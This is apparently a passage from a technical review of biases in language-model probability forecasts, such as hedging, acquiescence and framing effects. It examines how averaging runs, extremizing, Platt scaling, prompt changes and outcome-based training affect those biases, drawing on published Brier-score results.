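The smaller negation error on dataset questions may not reflect better judgment. Many of these questions ask whether a share price will rise, and a model that gives about 50 percent for both the question and its opposite passes the test. In the nested series, the forecast for each event exceeded the forecast for the next, broader event by an average of 1.9 points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

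Most of the negation error came from random variation between runs, not from the wording. Averaging ten runs cut the error by 76 percent. Averaging would have cut purely random error by 90 percent, which implies that random variation caused about 85 percent of the error in single runs. The rest corresponds to a typical miss of about 8 points, and some of that may be because the search tool found different articles for a question and its opposite.

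A squared error also hides the direction of the miss, because a pair that sums to 1.2 and one that sums to 0.8 both add 0.04. A negation error of 0.047 therefore cannot by itself show acquiescence. But the direction can be worked out from another experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues multiplied every forecast by the same number slightly below 1. This shrinks nested violations in exact proportion, and they fell by 4.9 percent, so the number was about 0.951. If S is the sum of a pair's two answers, the published errors before and after are

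mean of (S − 1)² = 0.0468

mean of (0.951 × S − 1)² = 0.0421

The only unknowns are the mean of S and the mean of S². Solving for the mean of S gives about 1.03, so the answers were too high by only about 1.5 points on average, compared with 2 to 8 points for most models in Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios. Acquiescence therefore explains at most a small part of GPT-5.1's negation error.

The same calculation gives an average sum of about 1.28 for the sets of exclusive outcomes. Hedging, a reluctance to give unlikely outcomes very low probabilities, or starting every question from 50 percent would each produce sums well above 1 for sets of three or more outcomes and close to 1 for negation pairs. These figures are not enough to tell the three explanations apart.

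The wording also affected accuracy. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. Models sometimes misread negated questions, which might explain the difference, but the study does not test this.

### Removing contradictions

The simplest fix is projection, which replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest set that obeys every rule. If a model gives 40 percent to a win by at least 1 point and 50 percent to a win by at least 5, projection changes both to 45. For a negation pair, it subtracts half the excess over 100 percent from each forecast. Yuan and colleagues found that projection removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent.

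The improvement is small because the projection ignores which forecast had better support. If the right probabilities in the election example are 50 and 40 percent, both answers improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first answer was correct and the projection makes it worse. The total squared distance from the right probabilities still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, and a projection can never increase that total. But the study scored only the original questions, so improvements on generated questions did not count.

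Asking GPT-5.1 itself to revise each group of forecasts to obey the rules worked less well. The revised forecasts satisfied every rule, but their Brier score was 4.0 percent worse than before the revision. The prompt included the questions and initial probabilities, but not the reasoning behind them.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the forecasts using that reasoning. For each question, the model receives the whole group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and explanations. Its forecast is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word, relative to "no". The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts.

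| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −82 to −90% |

The reconciler lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. It was more accurate than projection, and the difference was statistically significant. It also lowered the score on the opposites of the questions by 20 percent, although training used outcomes only for the original questions.

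Most of the gain in accuracy depended on having the written evidence in GPT-5.1's explanations to reread, not on greater coherence. The full method improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Without the explanations, the improvement was only 2.7 percent, even though coherence violations still fell by 79 to 87 percent. When the researchers removed coherence from the training objective, the score improved by 9.7 percent, and violations fell by 37 to 67 percent. When they replaced the related questions with ten runs of the same question, the score improved by 8.9 percent. Neither improvement differed significantly from the full method's.

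An earlier experiment by Paleka and colleagues had a similar result. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers so that no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. This reduced violations of the consistency rules they targeted, but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

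## What averaging and extremizing do to each bias

Forecasting systems usually run a model several times on each question and average the answers. Some then extremize the average. Both steps use only the numbers, so anyone with stored forecasts can test them. A simple model of one run shows what they do to each bias:

stated log odds = warranted log odds / a + c + e

The number a is above 1 when the model hedges. The shift c is the same in every run, as when a question's wording raises every answer. The error e differs from run to run. Averaging many runs shrinks e toward zero but leaves a and c as they were. Multiplying the average by a then gives

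warranted log odds + a × c + a × (what remains of e)

Extremizing therefore removes the hedging and magnifies the other two errors. Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed essentially this model, without c, for human forecasts in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), and estimated a from resolved questions.

### What averaging removes

Suppose one run gives a probability of 45 percent, another gives 85 percent, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.3025 and 0.0225, which average 0.1625, but the averaged forecast of 65 percent scores 0.1225. The improvement of 0.04 is the variance of the two answers, and it would be the same if the event did not happen. Murphy proves in general that an averaged forecast never scores worse than its runs do on average, although a single run can beat it by luck.

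Averaging five runs gives 80 percent of the improvement possible from averaging, and ten runs give 90 percent. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. Variation between runs therefore added about 0.0047 to the single-forecast score, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. The remaining error comes from the uncertainty of the events, missing information and any bias that all the runs share.

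GPT-5.1 with web search varied more. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs lowered its Brier score by 6.6 percent, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a scatter between runs of about 10 or 11 percentage points. The negation pairs imply about 14 points, perhaps because answers to reversed questions vary more. The trained reconciler scored better than this plain average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

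Averaging helps little when the runs already agree. Murphy's running list of evidence cut the scatter between runs on market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also saw the market price. Scatter of 3 points adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score.

The choice of average hardly mattered for Alur and colleagues. The median of ten runs scored 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest run scored 0.1142. The choice matters more for a single question near 0 or 1. If nine runs give 0.1 percent and one gives 20 percent, the mean is 2.1 percent, the median is 0.1 percent, and averaging the log odds gives 0.17 percent. The mean can thus avoid the extremes even when nine of the ten runs do not. But the tenth run may be the only one that found the decisive article, in which case the mean is the safest of the three.

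Murphy prefers averaging log odds, partly because failed runs distort the result less. If four runs say 95 percent and a fifth crashes and defaults to 50 percent, the mean falls to 86 percent but the log-odds average falls only to 91 percent. Averaging log odds gave a small boost in his tests, though his proof covers only the ordinary mean.

Asking a language model to combine the runs is less reliable than averaging them. Alur and colleagues had one model pick the best of ten forecasts, which scored 0.1191, and had another write a new forecast after reading all ten, which scored 0.1168. Both did worse than the plain mean, and the models' reasoning showed that they gave outliers too much weight. A version that could run new searches to settle disagreements scored 0.1125. In preliminary tests, Murphy found a similar method worse than the mean.

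### Why an average ends up too close to 50 percent

The usual argument for extremizing comes from research on groups of people. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues made it in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

Averaging probabilities can pull a forecast toward 50 percent, partly because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. Suppose the right forecast is 95 percent, and two people misjudge it by 1.5 in log odds in opposite directions, so one says 98.8 percent and the other 80.9 percent. The mean of their forecasts is 90 percent, because there is much less room above 95 percent than below it. The median of a large group avoids this problem, at least roughly, as does the average of the log odds.

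The other reason is separate evidence, as with Carla and her two files, and the gap grows with the number of people. If ten people start from even odds and each holds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 60 percent, all the evidence together justifies 98 percent. Taking the mean, the median or the average log odds of their forecasts gives only 60 percent.

How far to extremize the average depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate. If the ten people had all read the same article, 60 percent would be right without any extremizing. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden studied evidence that partly overlaps in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022). They assumed that each expert's information adds less when more of the other experts' information is already known, and looked for an extremizing factor that performs well in the worst case. As the number of experts grows,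 that factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73.

Their result moves the average away from the prior, the estimate that someone would make before seeing any expert's evidence. Alur and colleagues instead move it away from 50 percent, which can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose 30 percent of similar questions resolve yes, and the runs average 40 percent because each found some evidence for the event. Moving the average away from the 30 percent prior raises it to 48 percent, while moving it away from 50 percent lowers it to 33 percent, as if the runs had found evidence against the event.

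### Ten runs are not ten experts

Repeated runs of one model share their training, their prompt and often the articles they retrieve. Without search, every run has the same information, so combining them adds none, and the argument for extremizing, which assumes that forecasts draw on separate evidence, does not apply.

When runs use search, small differences in what they find can justify extremizing their average. Suppose 92 percent of each run's log odds comes from evidence that all ten runs saw, and 8 percent from evidence that only that run found. The full evidence then justifies 0.92 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.72 times the average log odds, almost exactly Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. Runs that choose their own searches could plausibly differ that much.

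But some differences between runs add no evidence. Alur and colleagues list three sources of instability: a run may miss key information, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, or produce an outlier. Only the first is a reason to extremize. The other two are part of the error e, which averaging should remove and extremizing would magnify.

The ends of the probability scale seem to have little effect on the average of model runs. If the effect were large, the median should clearly beat the mean, as it does for members of the public answering the same ForecastBench questions (0.1450 against 0.1586, with about 49 answers per question). The median and mean differ by only 0.0002 for ten runs of the AIA Forecaster. Careless answers may also worsen the public's mean, so the scale may not explain that whole gap.

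The remaining reason, which research on human groups does not need, is that the model hedges in every run. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same articles in every run and fitting one slope to the single runs and another to their mean. A slope above 1 for the single runs would show hedging. If only the mean needed a slope above 1, averaging would be the cause.

### What the fixed factor gained

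Alur and colleagues used the factor √3 without fitting it to their questions, to avoid tuning the system to one benchmark. It improved the forecasts on the 498 questions more than averaging did.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten, then slope √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average log odds of ten, then slope √3 | 0.1085 |
| Mean of ten, Platt scaling fitted to the other questions in the set | 0.1071 |

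The fitted version beat the fixed one by only 0.0005, so the exact factor matters little. Platt scaling fitted to a different benchmark still helped, but less (0.1104). Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60 and 80 percent, followed by those between 20 and 40 percent. Forecasts near 50 percent barely move, and those near 0 or 100 percent have little room to improve under the Brier score.

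Extremizing can also improve people's forecasts. Alur and colleagues extremized the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on each question. This improved the score, and the best factor was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. A system's need for extremizing is therefore weak evidence that safety training or anything else about the model causes hedging.

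The model's factor is larger than the people's, even though eight people bring more separate evidence than ten runs of one model. If separate evidence alone determined the factor, the people's would be larger. Hedging within each run would explain why the model's is larger, though chance could also explain some of the difference. By a rough calculation, 498 independent questions determine a slope of this size only to within about 0.4 in either direction, and ForecastBench questions are not fully independent.

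Platt scaling produced a larger gain for Metaculus' bots from the first half of 2025, at 0.016 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the 0.016 gain. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes 424 questions in the first quarter, 57 percent of them yes-or-no, and Metaculus ran another 348 questions in the second. Fitting Platt scaling's two parameters to the first quarter's yes-or-no questions alone would create a false gain of only about 0.001 or 0.002.

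But a bias toward yes could account for most of the improvement on its own. Removing a uniform bias of 12 points, the size that Schoenegger and colleagues found in an earlier Metaculus tournament, would improve the Brier score by 0.12² = 0.0144 without any extremizing. The AIA Forecaster's gain cannot come from a fitted intercept, because its correction is fixed and has no intercept.

### The same factor on GPT-5.1

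In the 2026 study of GPT-5.1, the √3 baseline worsened the Brier score by 1.7 percent, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

| Measure | Mean of ten runs | Slope √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −6.6% | +1.7% |
| Negation error | −76% | +61% |
| Exclusive outcomes, squared error | −21% | −5% |
| Nested events, violation | −53% | +5% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers extremized single runs. The paper describes the input as an individual forecast in one place and an ensemble mean in another, but its baseline of 0.1517 is the single-run score. Alur and colleagues instead extremized the mean of ten runs.

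That matters because extremizing also magnifies the scatter. Take the runs that said 45 and 85 percent, and suppose 80 was right.

| Forecast | As stated | After slope √3 | Expected Brier loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 45%, 85% | 41%, 95% | 0.063 | 0.086 |
| Mean of the two | 65% | 75% | 0.023 | 0.003 |

The same two answers are overconfident individually but underconfident when averaged, so anyone who claims that a model hedges should specify whether they mean single runs or averages.

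By a rough estimate from the published figures, random variation between runs accounts for all of the rise in Brier score after extremizing. This variation makes up about 85 percent of the negation error, which rose by 61 percent. If it grew in the same proportion on the original questions, it added about 0.007 to the Brier score. The score rose by only 0.0025, so the rest of the error must have fallen by about 0.004. On that estimate, averaging many extremized runs of GPT-5.1 would score about 3 percent better than averaging the plain ones. The study does not report this comparison, although its ten runs would be enough to check it.

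The result does not rule out mild hedging, even for single runs. A slope of 1.73 scored slightly worse than no change, which is a slope of 1. If the score changes smoothly around its best slope, this suggests that the best slope is below about 1.4 but could still be above 1.

The questions may also have contributed. Extremizing a 55 percent forecast on a coin flip gives 59 percent and adds about 0.005 to the expected score, and many dataset questions are close to coin flips. The older AIA test also included such questions, but the two studies weight them differently. The GPT-5.1 study gives market and dataset questions equal weight and reports the effect of extremizing only for the two combined.

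The models also differ. The AIA Forecaster used OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5.1, a later model, may hedge less. The prompt probably doesn't explain the different results, because GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that scoring penalizes overconfidence, which should push forecasts toward 50 percent and make extremizing more useful.

The evidence therefore supports extremizing an average of several runs, and is a good reason not to extremize a single run by the same amount.

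### Extremizing a forecast that leans toward yes

Suppose the right forecast is 50 percent, but an acquiescent model gives 58 percent, so its log odds are 0.32 too high. Extremizing by multiplying the log odds by √3 increases that error to 0.56 and moves the forecast to 64 percent. If the model also gives 58 percent for the opposite question, the two forecasts sum to 116 percent before extremizing and 127 percent after. The expected Brier loss from the error nearly triples, from 0.0064 to 0.0185. Averaging more runs before extremizing doesn't help, because every run has the same bias.

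Extremizing by a factor of √3 widens the gaps between similar forecasts, in percentage points, when the forecasts lie between 24 and 76 percent, and narrows them outside that range. At 50 percent the gaps grow by a factor of 1.73. This widening is why negation errors rose so much in the GPT-5.1 study. For sets of exclusive outcomes, the original forecasts added up to too much. These sums improved slightly because most outcomes in a set of three or more have forecasts below 50 percent, and extremizing lowers those forecasts.

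A bias toward yes can also make extremizing look better than it is. An example is the earlier forecaster who weighs the evidence correctly but starts from 50 percent on questions that resolve yes 30 percent of the time.

| Warranted | Stated | After slope √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 9% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 81% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

This forecaster does not hedge, but extremizing almost perfectly corrects its forecasts for events that deserve 10 percent and makes its forecasts of 70 and 84 percent much worse. If most questions are about unlikely events, as on many prediction markets, the overall score improves, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model was hedging. Some of the AIA Forecaster's gain could come from this effect. Measuring the gain separately for forecasts above and below 50 percent would test this, because extremizing should improve both if the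 model was hedging.

Extremizing also removes justified caution. A system that misreads 4 percent of its questions should forecast about 98 percent when it would otherwise forecast 99.9. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns 98 percent into 99.88. The Brier score barely changes, but the expected logarithmic score falls by about 3.8 points per question on Metaculus's scale. A cap applied after extremizing would prevent most of this loss. If the software instead applies a 2 percent floor before extremizing, every forecast it raised to 2 percent becomes 0.12 percent.

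### Fitted intercepts and separate fits for each source

A fitted intercept can remove a shift that a slope would magnify. In the example of 58 percent, a slope of √3 with an intercept of −0.56 brings both answers back to 50 percent, so they sum to 1 again.

An intercept fails on reversed questions if the bias comes from a wrong base rate rather than acquiescence. Suppose a model gives 30 percent to events that happen 15 percent of the time, and 70 percent to their opposites, which happen 85 percent of the time. An intercept of −0.89 fitted to the original questions corrects the 30 percent to 15 but lowers the 70 percent to 49, so the two forecasts sum to 0.64 instead of 1. A developer who fits an intercept to ordinary forecasting questions should not apply it to questions about whether things will stay as they are.

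A model's forecasts can lean toward one answer even when the fitted intercept is near zero. Neyman and Roughgarden's argument requires moving forecasts away from the prior. If the prior is 30 percent instead of 50, this is the same as applying a slope of √3 and an intercept of +0.62. Correcting the acquiescence in the example takes an intercept of −0.56, so a model that needed both corrections would have a fitted intercept of about +0.06.

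Murphy tested Platt scaling with an intercept and found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, the scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model saw market prices and by 1.48 when it did not. Near an index of 70, one point corresponds to about 0.006 in Brier score. These gains may be a little too large, because Murphy left out only one forecast at a time when fitting, so forecasts for other dates on the same question could stay in the fitting data.

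Adding an offset for each question source raised the gains on Kimi K2.5 to 0.98 and 1.80 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, explains that the offsets avoid shrinking extreme forecasts too much for sources where nearly all answers are yes or nearly all are no. For example, a model may be overconfident about share prices, so the slope fitted to all sources together might be 0.7. That would turn a well-founded 1 percent forecast of a tenfold surge in conflict into 4 percent. An offset of −1.38 for the conflict source would restore the 1 percent.

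Fitting one offset per source can be too coarse. ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions include some about new vaccines, which practically never resolve yes, and some about swimming records, which resolve yes 99 percent of the time. With a slope of 0.7, an offset that restores the vaccine forecasts to 1 percent lowers a correct 99 percent forecast for a swimming record to 86 percent. The fit would need a separate offset for each type of question, or at least a separate slope for each source.

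Making more separate fits leaves fewer questions for each one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, handled this by blending each source's own fit with a fit to all sources together. The source's own fit gets a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions from that source, so the weight is 29 percent with 20 questions and 91 percent with 500. They used this method on 4,974 questions to combine forecasts from four language models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. At each step they fitted only to questions that had already resolved.

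Their combination had a Brier score 3.35 percent lower than the existing forecast after recalibration. Separate fits also beat a single common one, but by less. Tiwari and colleagues prove why the benefit is often small. For one language model and one existing forecast, the gain from separate fits is the average over sources of

(mean squared disagreement between the two forecasts) × (source's best weight − best common weight)²

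If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 points, and two equally common sources need weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the model, the gain from fitting the weights separately is 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004. This assumes that the best weights are known, and errors in estimating them can easily cancel that gain. The same reasoning applies approximately to slopes and offsets. Separate fits are worthwhile when sources err in opposite directions, as Murphy found for Polymarket and temperature questions, but add little when their errors differ only in size.

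### Each bias under each remedy

In the table, "measured" marks results from scored or compared forecasts, and "derived" marks results that follow from the arithmetic but have not yet been tested on real forecasts.

| Bias | Averaging runs | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted intercept | Separate fits per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging toward 50% | Stays if all runs hedge; combining separate evidence adds to it (derived) | Score improved by 0.0064 on means of ten runs, worsened by 0.0025 on single runs (measured) | No help with a symmetric pull toward 50% (derived) | Separate slopes help if hedging differs by source; offsets alone do not (derived) |
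| Avoidance of extremes | Stays; one dissenting run can add to it (derived) | Turns 3% into 0.2%, whether or not the evidence supports it (derived) | Helps at one end of the scale and hurts at the other (derived) | Can restore extreme forecasts where nearly all answers are the same (derived) |
| Yes-lean | Stays (derived) | Shrinks for unlikely events, grows for forecasts between 50% and 76% (derived) | Removes the average lean on similar questions (derived); Platt scaling gained 0.016 on Metaculus bots, but the intercept's share is unclear (measured) | Small preliminary gain for Kimi K2.5, no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro (measured) |
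| Framing sensitivity | Negation error fell 76% (measured); the effect of a fixed wording stays (derived) | Negation error rose 61% on single runs (measured) | Removes acquiescence but breaks coherent pairs if the lean comes from a wrong base rate (derived) | Same as a single intercept, source by source (derived) |

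## What prompting and training do to each bias

Averaging and extremizing change a forecast after the model has produced it, so they can't help a forecaster like Eve, who says 55 percent on questions that should get different answers. A different prompt or further training might help, because either can change the reasoning behind the forecast.

### Prompts that change the reasoning

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that asked only for a probability between 0 and 100 percent. Most of the prompts added one instruction to the control. The researchers tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, and gave the models no news.

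| Added instruction | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.3% | 13.4 points | |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |
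| Write five candidate answers and pick the best | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Earn a tip that grows with distance from 50% | 45.8% | 16.0 | +0.006 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian and five-candidate prompts differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found significant gains of 0.019 for the frequency prompt and 0.016 for the base-rate prompt. These gains are plausible but small, and they are unproven because the analysis treats nearly 400 forecasts per prompt as independent when they cover only 100 questions.

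The study measured accuracy but did not report a calibration curve or the share of questions that resolved yes, so the average forecasts give only a hint about the yes-lean. The base-rate prompt lowered the average forecast by 2.5 points. If 30 percent of the questions resolved yes, that shift alone improved the Brier score by about 0.007, roughly half of the gain, but if 45 percent did, it contributed nothing.

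A second experiment with six models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combined the base-rate and frequency instructions. The average forecast fell to 38.4 percent, but the estimated gain was only 0.004. Either the earlier improvement did not come from lower forecasts, or the combined prompt pushed forecasts too low.

The other evidence that using base rates helps is also indirect. Among the prize winners in Metaculus' fall 2025 survey, 40 percent of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of the lower half. Those percentages represent only about six bots and one bot, and careful builders may also do many other things right. Lu and Zhang's base-rate prompt lowered a measured lean toward yes by ten points, but they tightened the article filter at the same time.

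The Bayesian result is surprising because a good forecaster should start from a prior and update it. The Brier score, where lower is better, rises with the variance of the forecasts and falls with twice their covariance with the outcomes, so spreading forecasts more widely improves the score only if they also track outcomes more closely. The Bayesian prompt raised the variance by 0.028 and worsened the score by 0.030, which suggests that the extra spread was almost entirely unrelated to outcomes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the variance by 0.015, but the score improved. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated Bayesian updating without doing it.

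One prompt, written by superforecasters for an earlier study, may have triggered acquiescence. It first turns the question into a statement, such as "Biden is the U.S. president on January 1 2025", then asks for the odds that the statement is true. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50 percent, while the averages for individual models ranged from 41.5 to 44.8 percent, and using it worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt also told the model to invent related statements and estimate conditional odds, so the rewording may not be the cause.

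### Instructions about the number itself

A warning against overconfidence had no measurable effect. The forecasts' average distance from 50 percent rose slightly, from 13.4 to 13.7 points, when the warning should have reduced it. This makes it less likely that the warning in Godzin's prompt kept his bot's forecasts close to 50 percent, though his bot used other models and had access to news.

None of the 37 prompts simply told the model to use the full range of probabilities. The closest was the tip, which promised $100 for a forecast of 0 or 100 percent and $2 less for each point closer to 50, where it paid nothing. The offer rewarded extreme answers whatever the outcome, so a model maximizing the tip would always answer 0 or 100. Forecasts moved toward the extremes by 2.6 points on average. An instruction not to favor round numbers did no better, with a statistically unreliable loss of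 0.011.

Pushing these forecasts outward should not have helped anyway, since they were probably not hedged. The control's Brier score was about 0.22, judging by the averages for each model and prompt. If s is the share of questions that resolved yes, then

Brier score = variance of forecasts + s(1 − s) − 2 × covariance + (average forecast − s)²

With s at 40 percent, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is about 0.028 and the variance of the forecasts is 0.034, so the slope is about 0.8, measured on probabilities instead of log odds. It stays below 1 for any s up to a half. The uncertainty is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.3 with 100 questions, but hedging of the size that √3 would correct should give a slope of about 1.5, which is above that range. These models gave forecasts near 50 percent because they had little information without news.

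### A prompt that won the test and lost the tournament

People writing prompts by hand may miss good ones, so Wilson of Metaculus automated the search in June 2025. A program started from the standard Metaculus prompt, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 alternatives, and scored them on 112 open questions. It then generated new prompts from the best five until it had tried 100. Wilson then tested the top prompts on 230 other questions. Every prompt received the same kind of news summary.

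The questions had not resolved, so Wilson scored each forecast p against the Metaculus community's forecast c:

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

This is the score p would earn on average if c were exactly right. Always answering 50 percent scores 0, and copying the community forecast scored 38.8 on the test questions.

| Model | Standard prompt | Two best prompts from the search |
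|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 and 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 and 18.1 |

The prompt search helped the weakest model most and did not help the strongest. The prompts it found for GPT-4.1, which rely heavily on arguing both sides, also helped OpenAI's o4-mini but hurt Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

The optimized GPT-4.1 prompt was then tested in the fall 2025 tournament, which scores forecasts against real outcomes. It averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71. Metaculus suggests possible reasons for the lower score, all untested. The community forecasts may have been out of date, or the training questions may not have resembled the tournament's.

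Scoring a model's forecasts against a crowd's can also teach the model the crowd's biases. Suppose the crowd forecasts 95 percent when the true probability is 99 percent. A prompt that moves the model's forecast from 95 to 99 percent loses 6.0 points in Wilson's test, although it would gain 3.6 on average if scored on outcomes. A prompt search that uses the crowd-based score will favor prompts that reproduce the crowd's avoidance of extremes or its lean toward yes.

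Metaculus also mentions that the test used single forecasts, while its live bots combine several. That could matter because some prompts improve a model mainly by making its forecasts vary less between runs. Such a prompt scores better when single runs are compared, but most of its advantage disappears when each bot averages five runs.

The gap may also be due to chance. In the spring 2026 tournament, the optimized bot averaged 6.84 points with a 95 percent interval from 3.10 to 10.57, so two-point differences between bots are hard to interpret. It finished seventh among the bots run by Metaculus. No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt appears in the published top twelve, so if one competed, it ranked below the optimized bot, reversing the earlier order.

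Neither this study nor its follow-up, which Metaculus published in May 2026, is known to have measured the direction of errors. The closest measure is Wilson's separate scoring of questions on which the community forecast was below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did poorly in both studies, though on few examples. Kacholia's thesis covering nine models, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, found that letting models analyze their own results and rewrite their own prompts did not improve their forecasts either.

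### Asking in several forms and combining the answers

A negation pair can remove acquiescence without any resolved questions. If a model gives p to a question and q to its opposite, the combined forecast is

(p + 1 − q) / 2

For the acquiescent model in the minister example, this gives the correct 20 percent. It does not correct hedging or a wrong base rate, because those biases leave the two probabilities summing to 1.

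Correcting for acquiescence is worthwhile when a model is strongly acquiescent. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, the wording added about 8 points to each of GLM-4.7-flash's answers. Removing a uniform error of that size would improve the Brier score by about 0.007, half the improvement from the best prompt in the table.

GPT-5.1 shows the opposite case. It was barely acquiescent, and it forecast the reversed questions less accurately, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152. The score of an average of two forecasts equals the average of their scores minus a quarter of their mean squared difference, so the combined forecast would have scored

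(0.152 + 0.176) / 2 − 0.047 / 4 ≈ 0.152

This is no better than asking the original question once, and asking it twice and averaging would have scored about 0.146. Reversing the question is therefore a good way to test whether a model is acquiescent, but it isn't worth doing routinely with a model that isn't.

Asking for several answers in one reply is even worse. The five-candidate prompt was the most harmful of the 37, and a prompt that had the model write three answers and pick the most consistent one also tended to hurt (+0.009). Answers in the same reply aren't independent, because the earlier ones influence the later ones. Both prompts also have the model choose an answer instead of averaging, which also failed for Alur and colleagues. The trained reconciler in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* avoids both problems, though most of its gain came from rereading the evidence.

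### How training on outcomes works

Suppose a model's evidence warrants a probability q and the model states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so the best answer is p = q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Hedging and leaning toward yes both lose reward, so a developer who trains on this score doesn't need to know which of them a model does.

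In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the outcome determines a reward for each, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If an event happens 80 percent of the time and the model gives two answers, 60 and 80 percent, then under the Brier score the 80 percent answer earns 0.12 more than the other when the event happens and 0.28 less when it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04, so training moves the model in the right direction in the long run, but one question in five moves it in the wrong direction. Forecasting therefore needs many more questions than mathematics, where a correct answer is always rewarded as correct.

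The effect of training also depends on how the reward uses the outcome. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models with 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of prediction-market questions and reported accuracy gains of 7 to 10 percent. They used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of its own answers with one marked as better. If the answer closer to the outcome is always marked as better, this is not a proper scoring rule. For an event with an 80 percent chance, an answer of 95 would be marked as better than 80 four times out of five, and how much worse it was the fifth time would not count. Enough training of this kind would make a hedging model overconfident. Under the Brier score, 95 does worse than 80 by about 0.02 on average.

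Training on the Brier score also does little to correct errors near 0 and 1, because the penalties for them are tiny and the outcomes are noisy. Avoidance of extreme probabilities should therefore be the last bias this training removes. The logarithmic score would penalize that bias more, but it is harder to train on.

### What outcome training has achieved

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, describes how Jeen, Aitchison and their colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" They used the Brier score as the reward because the logarithmic score made training less stable. They ran a live-style test of the model on questions from Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, using a logarithmic score that gives 0 for a 50 percent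 forecast and 100 for perfect foresight.

The score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. A version trained without Mantic's research and forecasting tools gained only 3 points and never reached 38.6.

Jeen and colleagues give no calibration or bias figures, so the source of the 7 points is unknown. Removing bias could account for all of them, since a model that forecasts 28 percent where 15 is right loses about 7 points on this scale. Knowing the base rate helps a great deal on these questions, as a constant forecast of 18.8 percent, the share that resolved yes one quarter earlier, scores 22.3. But reading the news better would also raise the score.

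The training questions all ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and most such questions resolve no. A model trained on them could learn to lower its probability for any statement, which would distort reversed questions just as a fitted intercept can. Reversing half of the training questions would guard against this.

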